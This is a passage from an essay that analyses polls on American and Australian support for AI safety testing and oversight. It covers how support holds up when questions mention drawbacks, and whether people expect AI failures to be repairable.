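Support for AI oversight can hold up when polls mention its drawbacks. The AI Policy Institute found 65 percent support for required review in a question that mentioned no drawback, and the same level of support for a formal review in one that warned of red tape, slower innovation and government control. The questions differed, so the comparison is rough, but the warnings clearly did not eliminate support. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 percent accepted slower development. Gallup found in 2025 that Americans preferred to keep rules for AI safety and security even if development slowed.

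However, the phrase "even if it slows down AI development" describes a drawback only to people who want AI to develop quickly. Most Americans already think it is moving too fast and would see a slowdown as a benefit. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down.

The Queensland survey asked Australians about harder trade-offs. Eighty percent said they would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 percent to 0.5 percent. About half would not accept even a 1 percent risk in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. Those benefits are large, and one is personal, but they are also hypothetical, which makes them easier to turn down.

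None of these pollsters asked people about paying for testing, whereas the carbon tax experiment included a price of $10 a month. If a law on testing added $10 a month to the price of a chatbot, or delayed a medical tool that a respondent's doctor wanted to use, support would probably fall somewhat, but nobody has measured by how much. The existing polls show that people support checks even when pollsters mention some downsides, but not how much of their own money or convenience they would give up.

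### How many people really expect a repair

The puzzle disappears if few people expect a repair. As the second section explained, there is no good measure of how many people do, and the newer polls do not provide one. They do show widespread fear of outcomes that nobody could repair. In September, 73 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac that they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Half of those in the Bryson Gillette poll thought it very likely that advanced AI would seriously harm humanity if companies developed it without proper safeguards.

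Someone can be concerned about a disaster and still think people would probably stop it. Jain's finding that 27 percent thought extinction likely is more informative, because a person cannot expect both extinction and recovery. The other 73 percent could hold almost any view about recovery.

People may also think that some AI failures can be repaired and others cannot. Many of the AI Policy Institute's questions mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control. A patch could stop a model from explaining how to make a biological weapon, but it could not cure people already infected. Someone might therefore trust engineers to correct a chatbot's mistakes and still want checks against the dangers these questions describe. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33 percent about AI agents acting on their own.

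Distrust of companies could have a similar effect. In the same poll, 74 percent of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Gallup found that only 27 percent trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. A person with these views might think that a company could fix a dangerous model but would delay, hide the fault or leave the victims to bear the losses, and so might not rely on repair.

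The belief that AI failures can be repaired easily and completely may therefore be less common than specialists assume, at least for the failures that pollsters describe. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect.

### Wanting both kinds of protection

People can also expect a repair and still want to prevent the failure, just as car buyers want both crash tests and recalls.

The polls give this explanation the most direct support. In the Bryson Gillette poll, many people supported regulating AI both like drugs and like software. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 86 percent wanted an off switch and 71 percent supported a law requiring safety tests before release. If the same people answered both questions, at least 57 percent wanted both. Some of that overlap may come from people who agree with every safety proposal, but the question about the law gave arguments on both sides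 and made it easy to say no.

Many optimists also want regulation, though less often than pessimists. In the first Annenberg survey, 43 percent of people who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country thought the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 83 percent of those who expected a very negative effect. Navigator Research found that 57 percent of people who love AI and 62 percent of frequent users wanted more regulation. Optimism about AI is the closest these polls come to measuring a hopeful view of how AI will turn out, but it is not the same as confidence in recovery, since a person might be optimistic because they expect few failures.

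The gap between 43 and 83 percent is also consistent with the possibility that confidence in recovery may make people less likely to support checks, even if most still support them. For example, if 85 percent of people who doubted recovery supported testing, and 65 percent of those who trusted it did, a poll of equal numbers from each group would find 75 percent support. That would look like near-consensus, even though support differed by 20 points between the groups.

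Some rules that apply before release, such as requiring an off switch or a stored earlier version of a model, may even appeal most to people who believe society can recover from AI failures, because engineers would have these tools when they need to fix one. People who think AI is beyond anyone's control might see no point in such rules.
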